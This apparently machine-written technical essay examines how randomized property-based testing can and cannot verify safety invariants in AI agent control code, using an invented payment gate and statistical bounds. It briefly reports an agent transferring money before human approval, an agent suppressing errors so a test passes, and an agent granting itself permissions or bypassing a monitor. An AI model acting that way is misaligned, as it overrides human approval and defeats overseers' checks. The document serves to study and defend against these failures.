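# Limits of randomized property testing for verifying agent safety guarantees

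## Agent control code, safety invariants and four ways to check them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. The model itself only writes text, and an ordinary program around it, called a harness, turns that text into actions. The agent's control code is the part of the harness that checks, holds, limits, records or stops the model's tool calls. Operators want guarantees from this code, for instance that it never pays out more than an agreed sum. Property-based testing, also called randomized property testing, is one way to look for violations. A test program generates many inputs, runs the control code on each, and checks a stated property every time. Because the test samples only thousands or millions of cases and the guarantee covers all of them, what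 we can conclude from a run with no violations depends on exactly what is guaranteed and which cases were not tested.

Existing tests leave much of this code unchecked. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the harness code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used open-source agents. The developers' own tests executed on average 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches, and line coverage ranged from 5% to 93% across projects. The tests detected only about a third of the small faults that the researchers introduced on purpose. A test generator built for the study found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was released.

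### From a proposed call to its effect

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues thirty design decisions, drawn mainly from one desktop agent. It treats the model as untrusted, so the model's reply is "a request, not a decision". Control code makes the decision, usually starting with a permission check. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such runtime, defines this check as a function of the tool, its arguments, the current state of the run and the active policy. The function returns allow, prompt or deny.

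The state belongs in that list because the same call can be harmless in one state and harmful in another. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then repeats the same upload command. The paper's policy engine allows the first upload and refuses the second.

"Prompt" means that the code holds the call and asks a person. If the person says yes, the code must apply that approval to the right request. Joshi points out that a harness with a single slot for "the current request" can apply a person's answer to a request they never saw, and that giving each request an identifier avoids this. While the harness runs, it must never answer an approval request itself.

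A spending limit adds up what the agent has used and stops the agent at a cap. For the cost of running the model, Joshi asks only that the run stop at or just after the cap, since the exact cost isn't known until after the request. A cap on payments can be strict because the code can check the amount before the money moves.

A halt should prevent anything new from starting, but work already under way may continue. In one mode of Joshi's agent, a user who interrupted a thirty-second command was immediately told it had been aborted, but the command ran to completion in all three trials. A payment can also continue outside the machine. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a business that pauses its booking agent after a $200 hotel payment gets no reply. Pausing stops new requests, but the earlier one may still be in the provider's queue and go through minutes later. A rule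 about halts has to specify whether a payment counts when it is sent or when it completes.

Finally, Joshi's rule for the audit record is to log a call with side effects before its tool starts, so that a crash cannot leave an action without a trace. The code also needs a rule for when no decision arrives. Code that fails closed refuses the call, and code that fails open lets it through and raises an alert. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested a governance system that checks calls at four places. At one of them, an integer of 2^53 or more made the code skip the policy check. Fail-closed sessions then refused the call without recording a decision, and fail-open sessions did not stop it. Five of 1,360 generated test cases exposed the defect, which the hand-written cases had missed.

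None of this constrains a call that bypasses the control code. Complete mediation, an old principle of computer security, requires every action with an outside effect to pass through that code. Nandi and colleagues list it among the assumptions of their payment service and explain that the service must also cover routes such as a second credential, or a second operator able to make a payment.

### Whether the code keeps its rules and whether the model behaves well

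These are separate questions, as a run from the banking simulation *Bank-World* (2026) shows. A manager had approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent, a Gemini model, then found evidence for a larger sum and submitted a new request for $51,800. It read that this request was still pending, and 85 seconds later it transferred the $51,800. The manager's approval came about three minutes after the transfer. The model behaved badly, and the transfer tool also accepted a sum that nobody had yet approved. Control code that matched each transfer to an existing approval would have blocked the call, but it would not have made the model behave any better.

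Experiments with such checks find the same split. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied agents that handle airline bookings with tools that execute any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the observed failures of a small model, gpt-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong and no tool raised an error. With four short deterministic checks in front of the tools, the share of tasks done correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The checks still blocked calls by a stronger model, gpt-5.2, in 43 of 250 trials. Both models are old, and newer ones may attempt fewer forbidden calls, but a lower rate would still depend on the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that models did not reliably keep to the permitted tools even when the prompt listed them, while a filter outside the model cut unauthorised calls to zero.

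*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states as a theorem that if the check is deterministic and correctly implemented, and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the check denies. The paper calls this "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM".

The separation makes the control code much easier to test than the whole agent. A tester can leave out the model and feed the code any sequence of calls, including ones that no current model would produce. But the tests only check whether the code follows the stated rules, and those rules may be poor. One of the four airline checks had a precision of just 5%, so nearly all of its refusals were mistaken, even if the code followed the rule correctly.

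### Safety invariants

The state of the control code is everything it holds at one moment: the status and amount of each request, the total paid so far, and whether a halt is in force. A trace is a sequence of operations, starting from the initial state, together with the states they lead to. A safety invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the control code can reach. Let R be the set of states that some finite sequence of operations can produce. A condition I is an invariant if I(s) is true for every s in R. If I is false in even one reachable state, it is not an invariant, however unlikely the sequence that leads there.

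Many rules concern the order of events, so no single call looks wrong when one is broken. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system in which an agent had to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before using it. The agent produced the estimate and used it without validating it, so the trace broke the rule even though each call was permitted. One can turn such a rule into a condition on states by recording earlier events in the state, for example by marking every payment to show whether a halt came before it.

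In the technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. For example, if the rule is that no payment may leave after a halt, a trace breaks it as soon as one does, whatever follows. "Every approved payment eventually goes out" is a liveness property. No finite trace can refute it, because a payment that has waited for a week may still leave tomorrow. Adding a deadline, such as "within 24 hours", turns it into a safety property, because missing the deadline is a definite violation.

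Because every test run is finite, a run can refute a safety invariant but never a pure liveness requirement. Enforcement is also limited, and Li and colleagues build on Schneider's result that a monitor that works by watching an execution and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. Control code that refuses every payment satisfies every invariant about payments but is useless, so a tester also needs to check that legitimate payments go through.

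### The payment gate

Agents already make payments under rules that people set in advance. *ActWithin* (2026) describes how the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles purchases when the user is away. The user approves an open mandate, which contains constraints and names the agent's signing key. The agent later presents this mandate along with a signed mandate for the particular purchase. A payment mandate fixes the payee, the amount, the payment instrument and the checkout it belongs to.

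A much smaller, invented gate is enough to compare methods of checking. It handles ten submitted payment requests through five operations, each of which names one request:

- submit enters the request with its amount;
- approve records a person's consent;
- cancel withdraws that consent;
- resubmit enters the request again, to wait for fresh consent;
- release sends the payment to the provider.

This gives fifty different commands that name a request. A further command, halt, names none and stops the gate. Three invariants apply to it:

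1. Released payments never total more than 1,000.
2. No release follows a halt.
3. No release rests on a cancelled approval.

The system contains four planted faults.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Invariant at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A | The gate reads the amount 65,535 as "no amount set" and skips the limit | 1 |
| B | When approve, cancel and resubmit of the same request come in direct succession, the gate releases it on the cancelled approval | 3 |
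| C | The gate checks the halt flag, and the release follows in a separate step | 2 |
| D | A second payment tool does not pass through the gate | 1, 2 and 3 |

The number in fault A is the largest that sixteen bits can hold, and programmers sometimes reserve such a value to mark a missing entry. Fault D violates complete mediation. It could break any of the three invariants because they apply to every outgoing payment, whatever its route.

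### Four ways to check the gate

A property-based test of the gate would generate random sequences of commands and check the invariants after every step. If an invariant fails, the tester can replay the sequence that broke it. Passing the test shows only that the generated sequences broke no invariant. In Joshi's catalogue, the label "Tested" on a rule about every case likewise means only that no counterexample turned up in the cases tried. Engineers on Amazon's S3 storage service use the method on a larger scale. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node* describes how they run random sequences of operations on the real code and on a small reference model, compare the results, and accept weaker guarantees than full verification in return for a lightweight, automated check.

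Coverage-guided fuzzing also tries random inputs, but it mutates earlier ones and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. A violation it finds is the same kind of evidence as one from a property-based test. When it finds no violation, it still provides a record of which code the inputs reached, but reaching a line once does not show that the line is safe for every value and in every order.

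In adversarial search, a program or person looks for a violation by using feedback from the gate or reasoning about its code. Finding one shows that someone who tries can break the rule, which matters more than how often random inputs break it if an attacker may influence the agent. If the search finds nothing, a stronger searcher or more effort might still find a violation.

Model checking and formal proof both try to show that an invariant holds in every case. A model checker explores all the states of a finite or bounded model of the gate. If it finds a violation, it returns the trace that led to it, which a tester should replay on the real code in case the model and the code differ. If it completes the search without finding one, the invariant holds throughout the model. A formal proof is a machine-checked argument that the invariant holds for every input and every sequence, of any length,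 that the model allows. A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret than a violating trace, because the invariant may be false or the argument may only be missing a step.

Success with either method depends on assumptions. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* describes formal verification as determining whether code will ever violate its specification on any input that meets the assumptions, which can be extensive. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy engine in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved properties of its policies there. Their guarantees still depend on the correct working of the operating system's kernel, the system-call tracing layer, the temporary file system, the network proxy, the step that infers what a command did, and Lean's proof kernel, compiler and runtime. A fault in any of these components,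 which form the proof's trusted base, could let a forbidden action through while the proof remained valid.

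## How a property-based test draws inputs and checks them

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Similar libraries now exist for many other languages. Hypothesis is the leading one for Python, and in April 2026 its developers released a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories.

An ordinary unit test runs the code on an input the programmer chose and compares the result with a known answer. In a property-based test, the programmer instead writes the property and a generator, which draws the inputs.

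### One test from draw to report

De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), in *Property-based testing in Python*, give the example of a deliberately broken addition function. It subtracts y from x whenever x is above 10,000. The property is that add(x, y) equals add(y, x). A failing run could go like this:

1. The generator draws two whole numbers, say x = 48,213 and y = 77.
2. If the property has a precondition, the library checks it and discards any input that doesn't meet it. Addition needs none, but a test of division would require that y is not zero.
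3. The library runs the code. Here add(48213, 77) returns 48,136, and add(77, 48213) returns 48,290.
4. The library checks the property. The two results differ, so the test has failed. Had they agreed, the library would have drawn new numbers, up to a set number of inputs or a time limit.
5. The library shrinks the failing input, which means that it looks for a simpler one that also fails. Hypothesis reports x = 10,001 and y = 1.

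Lowering either number by one makes the failure disappear, because the function adds correctly at x = 10,000, and adding and subtracting y give the same result when y = 0. The report therefore points almost directly to the faulty line.

QuickCheck shrinks a failing input greedily. It tries a list of slightly simpler versions, moves to the first that still fails, and repeats this until none of the simpler versions fails. The result is only locally minimal, so a smaller failing input with a quite different shape may exist. In QuickCheck, testers write the shrinking rules for their own data types. Hypothesis avoids this by simplifying the record of random choices from which the generator built the input.

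### Sequences of operations and a reference model

The payment gate needs a stateful test, in which the generator draws a whole sequence of operations. The test starts a fresh copy of the system and runs the operations one by one on both that copy and a reference model, a much simpler program that predicts what the system should do. After every operation, the test compares the system with the model and checks the invariants. To shrink a failing sequence, the library deletes operations as long as the remaining sequence still fails.

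A test of the gate's three invariants could look like this:

```
test gate_keeps_its_rules
    amounts  = draw ten whole numbers from 0 to 65,535
    commands = draw a list from the fifty commands, all equally likely
    in half of the tests, put one halt at a random place in the list

    provider = fake provider that records every payment it receives
    gate     = new gate(amounts, provider)
    model    = new model(amounts)

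    for each command c in commands
        expected = model.step(c)     -- payment that should go out now, or none
        gate.step(c)
        sent = what the provider received during this step

        check total of all payments received <= 1,000       -- invariant 1
        if sent is not empty
            check that the model has seen no halt            -- invariant 2
            check that the consent for sent is not cancelled -- invariant 3
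        check sent = expected
```

The test reads the payments from the fake provider because a fault in the gate could also corrupt the gate's own total. The last check catches the opposite error, where the gate refuses payments it should make.

Stateful tests often have preconditions that skip operations that make no sense in the current state, such as releasing a request that nobody has submitted. In a safety test, these preconditions can remove the cases that most need checking. Invariant 2 concerns release commands that arrive after a halt, so the generator has to keep sending them. The gate should refuse these commands, and the model predicts that it will.

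### What the generator makes likely

The pseudocode draws every amount from 0 to 65,535 with equal probability. Only 1,001 of these 65,536 values, about 1.5%, are small enough for the gate to pay at all. Nearly every request is too large, so the test rarely reaches a state where several payments add up to almost the limit. Drawing amounts from 1 to 400 would solve that problem, but then 65,535 would never come up and the test couldn't find fault A however long it ran. A better generator draws mostly small amounts and occasionally a special value, such as 0, 1,000, 1,001 or the maximum, 65,535.

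Fault B requires approve, cancel and resubmit of the same request in direct succession. With fifty equally likely commands, three consecutive commands form this sequence with probability 10/50³, or 1 in 12,500. Suppose the generator instead picks the operation and the request separately, and half the time reuses the request from the previous command. Two consecutive commands then use the same request with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, up from 0.1. The probability of the full sequence rises about thirtyfold, to (1/5)³ × 0.55², or about 1 in 413. However, sequences that switch between many requests become rarer, and some other fault might require one of those.

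Preconditions can also distort what a test covers. In *Etna*, a platform for comparing generators, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain this with binary search trees, where each key is greater than everything to its left and smaller than everything to its right. A test might check that inserting a key into a valid tree leaves it valid. The simplest generator draws any tree, and the precondition discards the invalid ones. But if n different keys are placed in a tree in random order, only one of the n! possible arrangements is valid, which is 1 in 120 for five keys and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. This slows the test, and nearly all the trees that remain are tiny, so even many passed tests give little evidence that the property holds for large trees.

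Tiny trees are sometimes enough to expose faults. Keles and colleagues note that this kind of filtering finds every fault in a well-known set for search trees. It does less well on red-black trees, which must also obey rules about colour and balance. They call it hopeless for a precondition as demanding as "a C program with no undefined behaviour".

One remedy is to write a generator by hand that produces only valid inputs. Such a generator can be very effective, but it can also be very hard to write. Generators of correctly typed programs, for example, have been research results in themselves. Testers can also adjust the size of the inputs and the weight the generator gives each choice. Tests on small inputs run quickly, but they miss faults that only larger inputs trigger.

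A constraint-solving generator uses the precondition to construct valid inputs. For a search tree, it would choose the key at the root and then draw keys for the left side only from the range below it. *Trace-Guided Synthesis of Effectful Test Generators* (Zhou, Desai et al., 2026) extends the idea to sequences of operations. The tester specifies what must have happened before each operation, such as a write to a key before a read of that key. A tool called Clouseau then builds a generator whose sequences respect these dependencies. Its generators were significantly more effective than the default random ones and competitive with handwritten ones. The gain depends on the specification, and if the specification imposes no constraints, Clouseau falls back to plain random testing.

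To compare such strategies, Etna uses programs with hand-planted faults, each known to violate a stated property. By default, a strategy gets ten 60-second trials per fault and counts as successful only if it finds the fault in all ten. Choosing a strategy is also difficult for ordinary developers. De Oliveira and colleagues examined 213 Stack Overflow questions about Hypothesis and found that 37% concerned generating inputs.

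### Six planted leaks and five generators

*Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (Hriţcu, Hughes and colleagues, 2013) measured how much the generator matters when testing the rule that secret data must not influence public output. Control code for agents now enforces similar rules. For example, the policy engine of Sistla and colleagues blocks the upload of a report that contains a confidential inventory.

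The system under test was a toy computer with seven instructions, a stack and a small memory. Every number in it carried a label, secret or public, and the computer had to pass the labels on correctly as it calculated. To check a property called noninterference, the test took two programs that differed only in their secret numbers and ran both until they halted. If the final memories differed in a public number or in the labels themselves, a secret had leaked.

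One leak QuickCheck found occurs in a four-instruction program. The program pushes a public 1 onto the stack, pushes a secret number that is either 0 or 1, stores the public 1 at the address given by the secret number, and halts. Anyone who can read the public memory sees which cell holds the 1, and so learns the secret.

Two programs drawn independently would almost never differ only in their secrets. The test therefore drew one program and made the second by changing the secret numbers in the first. Both programs also had to halt normally, so the test discarded pairs in which either one crashed.

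They planted six faults, one at a time, and ran each generator for up to five minutes per fault. The simplest generator drew every instruction with equal probability. They then improved it in steps:

- weighted: push and halt come up more often;
- groups: the generator also draws short runs of instructions that make sense together, such as two pushes and a store;
- valid addresses: in addition, it prefers numbers that are real memory addresses;
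- by execution: it runs the program while building it, and adds only instructions that don't crash the computer in its current state.

The table gives the average time to the first failure.

| Planted fault | Uniform | Weighted | Groups | Valid addresses | By execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add labels every sum public | 83 s | 5.3 s | 0.56 s | 30 ms | 0.87 ms |
| Push labels every constant public | 3.6 s | 0.31 s | 0.21 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.01 ms |
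| Load ignores that the address was secret | not found | not found | 73 s | 2.3 s | 4.0 ms |
| Store ignores that the address was secret when it labels the number | not found | not found | 38 s | 32 s | 1.2 s |
| Store through a secret address can overwrite public data | 47 s | 1.7 s | 0.85 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Store labels every number public | 7.7 s | 0.43 s | 0.41 ms | 0.31 ms | 0.02 ms |
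| Tests per second | 24,129 | 11,466 | 8,541 | 7,915 | 3,284 |
| Share of tests discarded | 79% | 62% | 65% | 59% | 4% |
| Average instructions executed | 0.47 | 2.69 | 3.86 | 4.22 | 11.60 |

The uniform generator ran the most tests per second and found the fewest faults. Its programs executed less than half an instruction on average, mostly because they tried to take a number from an empty stack. It ran on the faulty load instruction for five minutes, or about seven million tests at its average speed, without a failure. The generator that builds programs by executing them ran at about a seventh of the speed and found the same fault in four milliseconds, or roughly a dozen tests.

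The researchers then added jumps, calls and returns, which brought the number of planted faults to fourteen. Their best generator failed to find one of them within five minutes, a fault that lets a program delete a return address from the stack. They then changed the property to compare the whole public state at the end, not just the memory, and the test found this fault in 52 seconds. Starting from arbitrary stacks and memories cut the time to 16 seconds, and comparing the two runs after every step cut it to 1.8 seconds. When they instead tested a property about a single step from any state, even a naive generator found the fault in 30 milliseconds, and with very small states the test found each of the fourteen faults in under 20 milliseconds.

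These shortcuts can cause false alarms, because an arbitrary starting state may be one that the system can never reach. If a test of the payment gate began with 1,200 already paid, invariant 1 would fail immediately and testers would learn nothing from the failure. The researchers saw no false alarms on their toy computer, but they had to prove that the single-step property implies the original one, and to find the extra conditions that make it true. Tests can also miss faults if the states are too small. With room for only one instruction, the single-step test can't detect one of the fourteen faults.

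Shrinking helped as well. For the faulty push instruction, failing programs typically had 20 to 40 instructions, and QuickCheck cut them down to four.

The researchers knew the planted faults and tuned their generators against them, which nobody can do with unknown faults. There is some evidence that the tuning also helped with faults they didn't know about. When Arthur Azevedo de Amorim, one of the researchers, and colleagues proved the single-step property for the corrected computer, they found no faults that testing had missed. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) extended the work to a more realistic machine with registers and memory that programs can allocate as they run. Their best methods quickly found more than 45 faults across the two machines, and failing tests guided them to the invariants they needed for a proof about the second machine.

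### Results on ordinary software and on agent monitors

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) collected 426 everyday programs that use Hypothesis and used mutants to measure how well the test suites of 40 projects detect faults. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault, and a test detects it by failing. The average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test.

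That difference is large, but comparing results per test favors property-based testing, because one property-based test runs many inputs and may execute far more code than one unit test. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing three automatic test generators for Java whose tests reached almost the same mutants. The property-based suite detected more of them, so its advantage doesn't come only from running more code. The advantage nearly disappeared on 57 of the classes, where all three tools detected between 23.3% and 23.4% of the mutants.

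A test's effectiveness also depends on the kind of property it checks. Ravi and Coblenz found that tests that look for exceptions, check types or check that a collection contains an item were over 19 times as effective at detecting mutants as other kinds. Those checks suit faults that make code crash or return the wrong sort of value. A gate that pays out 1,001 doesn't crash or return the wrong sort of value, so the figure of 50 is weak evidence about tests of a spending limit.

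Writing good properties takes effort, and AI agents can now do much of it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a Python package, infers properties from its code and documentation, writes Hypothesis tests and investigates the failures. The agent produced 984 bug reports on 100 packages. The researchers had the model score all the reports, then reviewed a random sample of 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% of the sample valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and would have reported 32% to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that scored highest under a later rubric, 18 were valid. Each valid bug cost about $10 to find.

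One of these bugs was in NumPy, a numerical library with more than 500 million downloads a month. A function that draws from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers, and the maintainers merged a fix. In another case, the property was wrong because the agent had assumed that a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. The maintainers replied that it was meant to return other days for the older Julian calendar. A newer model than Opus 4.1 would probably write better tests, but only the maintainers could have settled what the Easter function was supposed to do.

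A test can also pass without checking anything. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz and colleagues, describes a test that passed because the agent had wrapped all of it in code that suppressed errors. When the agent noticed and removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a real bug. The study measured how many bug reports were right, but it couldn't measure how many bugs the agent missed, since nobody knows how many the packages contain.

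The closest evidence to the payment gate comes from *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), which tests a monitor that checks agents' tool calls. The simulated agents organise medical evacuations and military supplies. The monitor checks where data and vehicles may go, the order in which things must happen, and the contents of documents, and it refuses calls that break a rule. The researchers first wrote nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences for each setting. With its strictest policy, the monitor stopped every attack and let every legitimate sequence through.

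They then generated 400 random variations per setting, changing details such as timings, distances, available data channels and harmless calls in between. These immediately exposed a defect. The monitor looked up the permission under one name when an agent opened a data channel to a partner, and under another when an agent sent a record directly. The handwritten attack on this rule involved no permission, so both lookups failed and the monitor correctly refused the call. The generated legitimate sequences did include a permission, and the monitor wrongly refused all 33 of them. As the paper puts it, "a designed suite tests the properties the designer had in mind". Shaw's tests of a governance system support this, since five of the generated cases exposed a skipped policy check.

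The defect made the monitor too strict, so it didn't break a safety rule. The study also found two safety failures that the generated sequences missed. Three tools could place a record somewhere without passing the location check, and an agent could grant itself the permission it needed. The researchers found these failures through audits, attempts to bypass the monitor, and a live run in which an agent found one of the bypasses by accident. Their generator varied the details of seven known kinds of scenario, and these failures required a different kind. After the fixes, the monitor made no errors on the generated sequences. This is good evidence that it handles those seven kinds correctly, but it provides very little evidence about other scenarios.

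### When new failures stop appearing

Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs per test. Of all the mutants that the tests found, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs. This percentage excludes mutants that the tests never found, so it does not establish that a short run finds most faults.

Early finds are mostly faults that are easy to trigger. If each input triggers a fault with probability p, independently of the others, then n inputs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty inputs find a fault with p = 1/10 about 88% of the time, one with p = 1/1,000 about 2% of the time, and one that needs a particular value out of 65,536 about 0.03% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, the last two figures rise to 63% and 1.5%. So when the curve of new finds rises steeply and then flattens, the easily triggered faults have run out, but several faults with p = 1/1,000,000 could remain without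 visibly changing the curve.

Because tests saturate early, a short run on every code change catches much of what the test can catch, although stopping at 20 inputs would have missed about a quarter of the mutants that Ravi and Coblenz's tests detected. Once longer runs stop finding anything, changing the generator or the property is likely to help more than drawing more inputs from the same distribution. A tester using the uniform generator could have seen the faulty load instruction pass seven million tests and mistaken that for saturation.

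## What a run without failures shows

Seven million tests without a failure justify concluding that any remaining fault shows up very rarely under that generator, and we can calculate how rarely. Applying this result to real use requires a further argument, which can fail completely if someone deliberately looks for the fault.

### The chance of missing a fault

A fault's trigger region is the set of inputs, sequences or timings on which it violates the property. If each test draws from that region with probability p, then N independent tests all miss the fault with probability

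(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation holds when p is small. With N = 1/p, the chance of a miss is about 1/e, so 10,000 tests miss a fault of probability 1 in 10,000 about 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p tests, or 30,000 here, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000.

A fault that one in 10,000 random tests triggers can cause failures every day in use. If real requests trigger it as often as the tests do, a gate that handles 100,000 requests a day fails about ten times a day. A tester could run 10,000 tests without a failure in a few seconds, release the gate, and typically see the first failure within a few hours.

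### The bound after N clean tests

A run of N tests without failures puts an upper bound on p, the chance that a test triggers any fault in the gate. The chance that all N tests pass is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were larger than that, N tests would produce a failure at least 95% of the time, so the value is a 95% upper bound on p.

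| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on p | Failures at that rate, with 100,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 a day |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2 a week |
| 110,000,000 | 0.0000027% | 1 a year |

The bound is an upper limit on the gate's failure rate, not an estimate of it, because a perfect gate would produce the same clean runs. The "95%" means that a gate with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the gate has a 95% probability of meeting the bound.

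*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule, which statisticians call the rule of three, to sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would give no harmful answers to a set of 313 prompts 73% of the time. Even for the largest set the paper reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, the bound after a run with no harmful answers is one in 701.

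N counts only independent tests. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), agents never broke a certain rule in 456 runs, but those runs covered only 114 tasks, and runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. Counting tasks gives a bound of 2.6% on the failure rate, while counting runs gives an optimistic 0.66%. In a stateful test of the payment gate, a sequence of a hundred commands is one test, because the commands share a state. Replaying saved sequences adds nothing to N. After fixing a fault, the tester has a new program and needs a fresh sample.

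John Rushby objected in 1992 to extrapolating at all from tested cases. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, but a program may behave quite differently on two neighbouring inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that modern statistics doesn't need continuity. The 3/N bound is a simple example. It predicts how often the generator would draw a bad input, but not what the gate will do on any particular untested input. Böhme also describes a certification scheme for medical devices that relied on random testing but did not specify how much was enough, so the security researchers decided mostly from experience.

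### Very low failure rates

Some industries require failure rates so low that no feasible run could confirm them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running in real time, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

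Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, which then vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in a million inputs, independently, they fail together once in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A second payment gate, written separately as a check on the first, may therefore add much less protection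 than one would expect from multiplying the two failure rates.

Expected test time is much shorter for systems that receive few inputs in use or whose inputs are quick to test, and this exception matters for control code. At 0.1 seconds per test, checking Butler and Finelli's requirement takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They considered the exception irrelevant to flight control. A payment gate, however, receives about one request a second in the example above, and a tester can run it without waiting for real payments. At 10,000 tests a second, the 110 million tests in the last row of the table take about three hours. Checking a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take roughly 40 years on one machine, or two weeks on a thousand.

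Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli's about what testing can establish. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing has made very long test runs feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test program exercises the system properly and detects wrong answers. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence one can collect about it. A hundred million tests of the gate may be easy to run, but passing them all shows little if the fake provider loses a payment or the generator never draws 65,535.

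### What a prior belief adds

The 3/N bound ignores anything the tester knew beforehand. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, which the test results then update. Suppose the tester starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After N clean tests, the updated density is (N + 1)(1 − p)^N. Averaging the chance of m more clean uses, (1 − p)^m, over this density gives

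(N + 1) / (N + m + 1)

After N clean tests, the chance that the gate handles the next N requests without a failure is about one half. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance that it gets through a day of 100,000 requests without a failure is 9%. Littlewood and Strigini derived the same rule for continuous operation, where a system that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of running for that long again without failing.

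Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since developers usually have some reason to trust their work. But they also calculated how much prior trust a strong conclusion requires. In their example, an observer wants to believe, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only about four percentage points.

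*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that when there are no failures, the result of Bayesian inference depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem by having the assessor state only a partial belief and then using the least favourable prior consistent with it.

A simple case shows how this works. An assessor believes with probability θ that the gate has no fault at all, and wants to claim that p is at most b. The least favourable prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, just above b, where the claim is false but a clean run is still as likely as possible. After N clean tests, confidence in the claim is

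θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^N)

With θ = 0.9, reaching 95% confidence takes about 0.75/b tests, a quarter of the classical bound of 3/b. With θ = 0.5 it takes 2.9/b, so the prior saves almost no tests, and with θ = 0.1 it takes 5.1/b. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a similar effect for self-driving cars, where high initial confidence could reduce the failure-free miles required to a feasible number.

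The 90% has to come from evidence other than the test run. Littlewood and Strigini see good engineering practice and proofs as such evidence, which supports the absence of faults rather than a particular low failure rate. They also complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so the right value of θ is largely a matter of judgment. Strigini (2025) notes that formalizing such an argument usually forces people to make a more modest claim.

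These calculations also assume independent draws from a stable pattern of use. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) say this assumption is approximate at best for a car's safety monitor, whose successive decisions may be linked. They also show that logs that record failures but not their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously. A payment log would have this defect if it counted wrongly refused and wrongly released payments together.

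### Property testing in theoretical computer science

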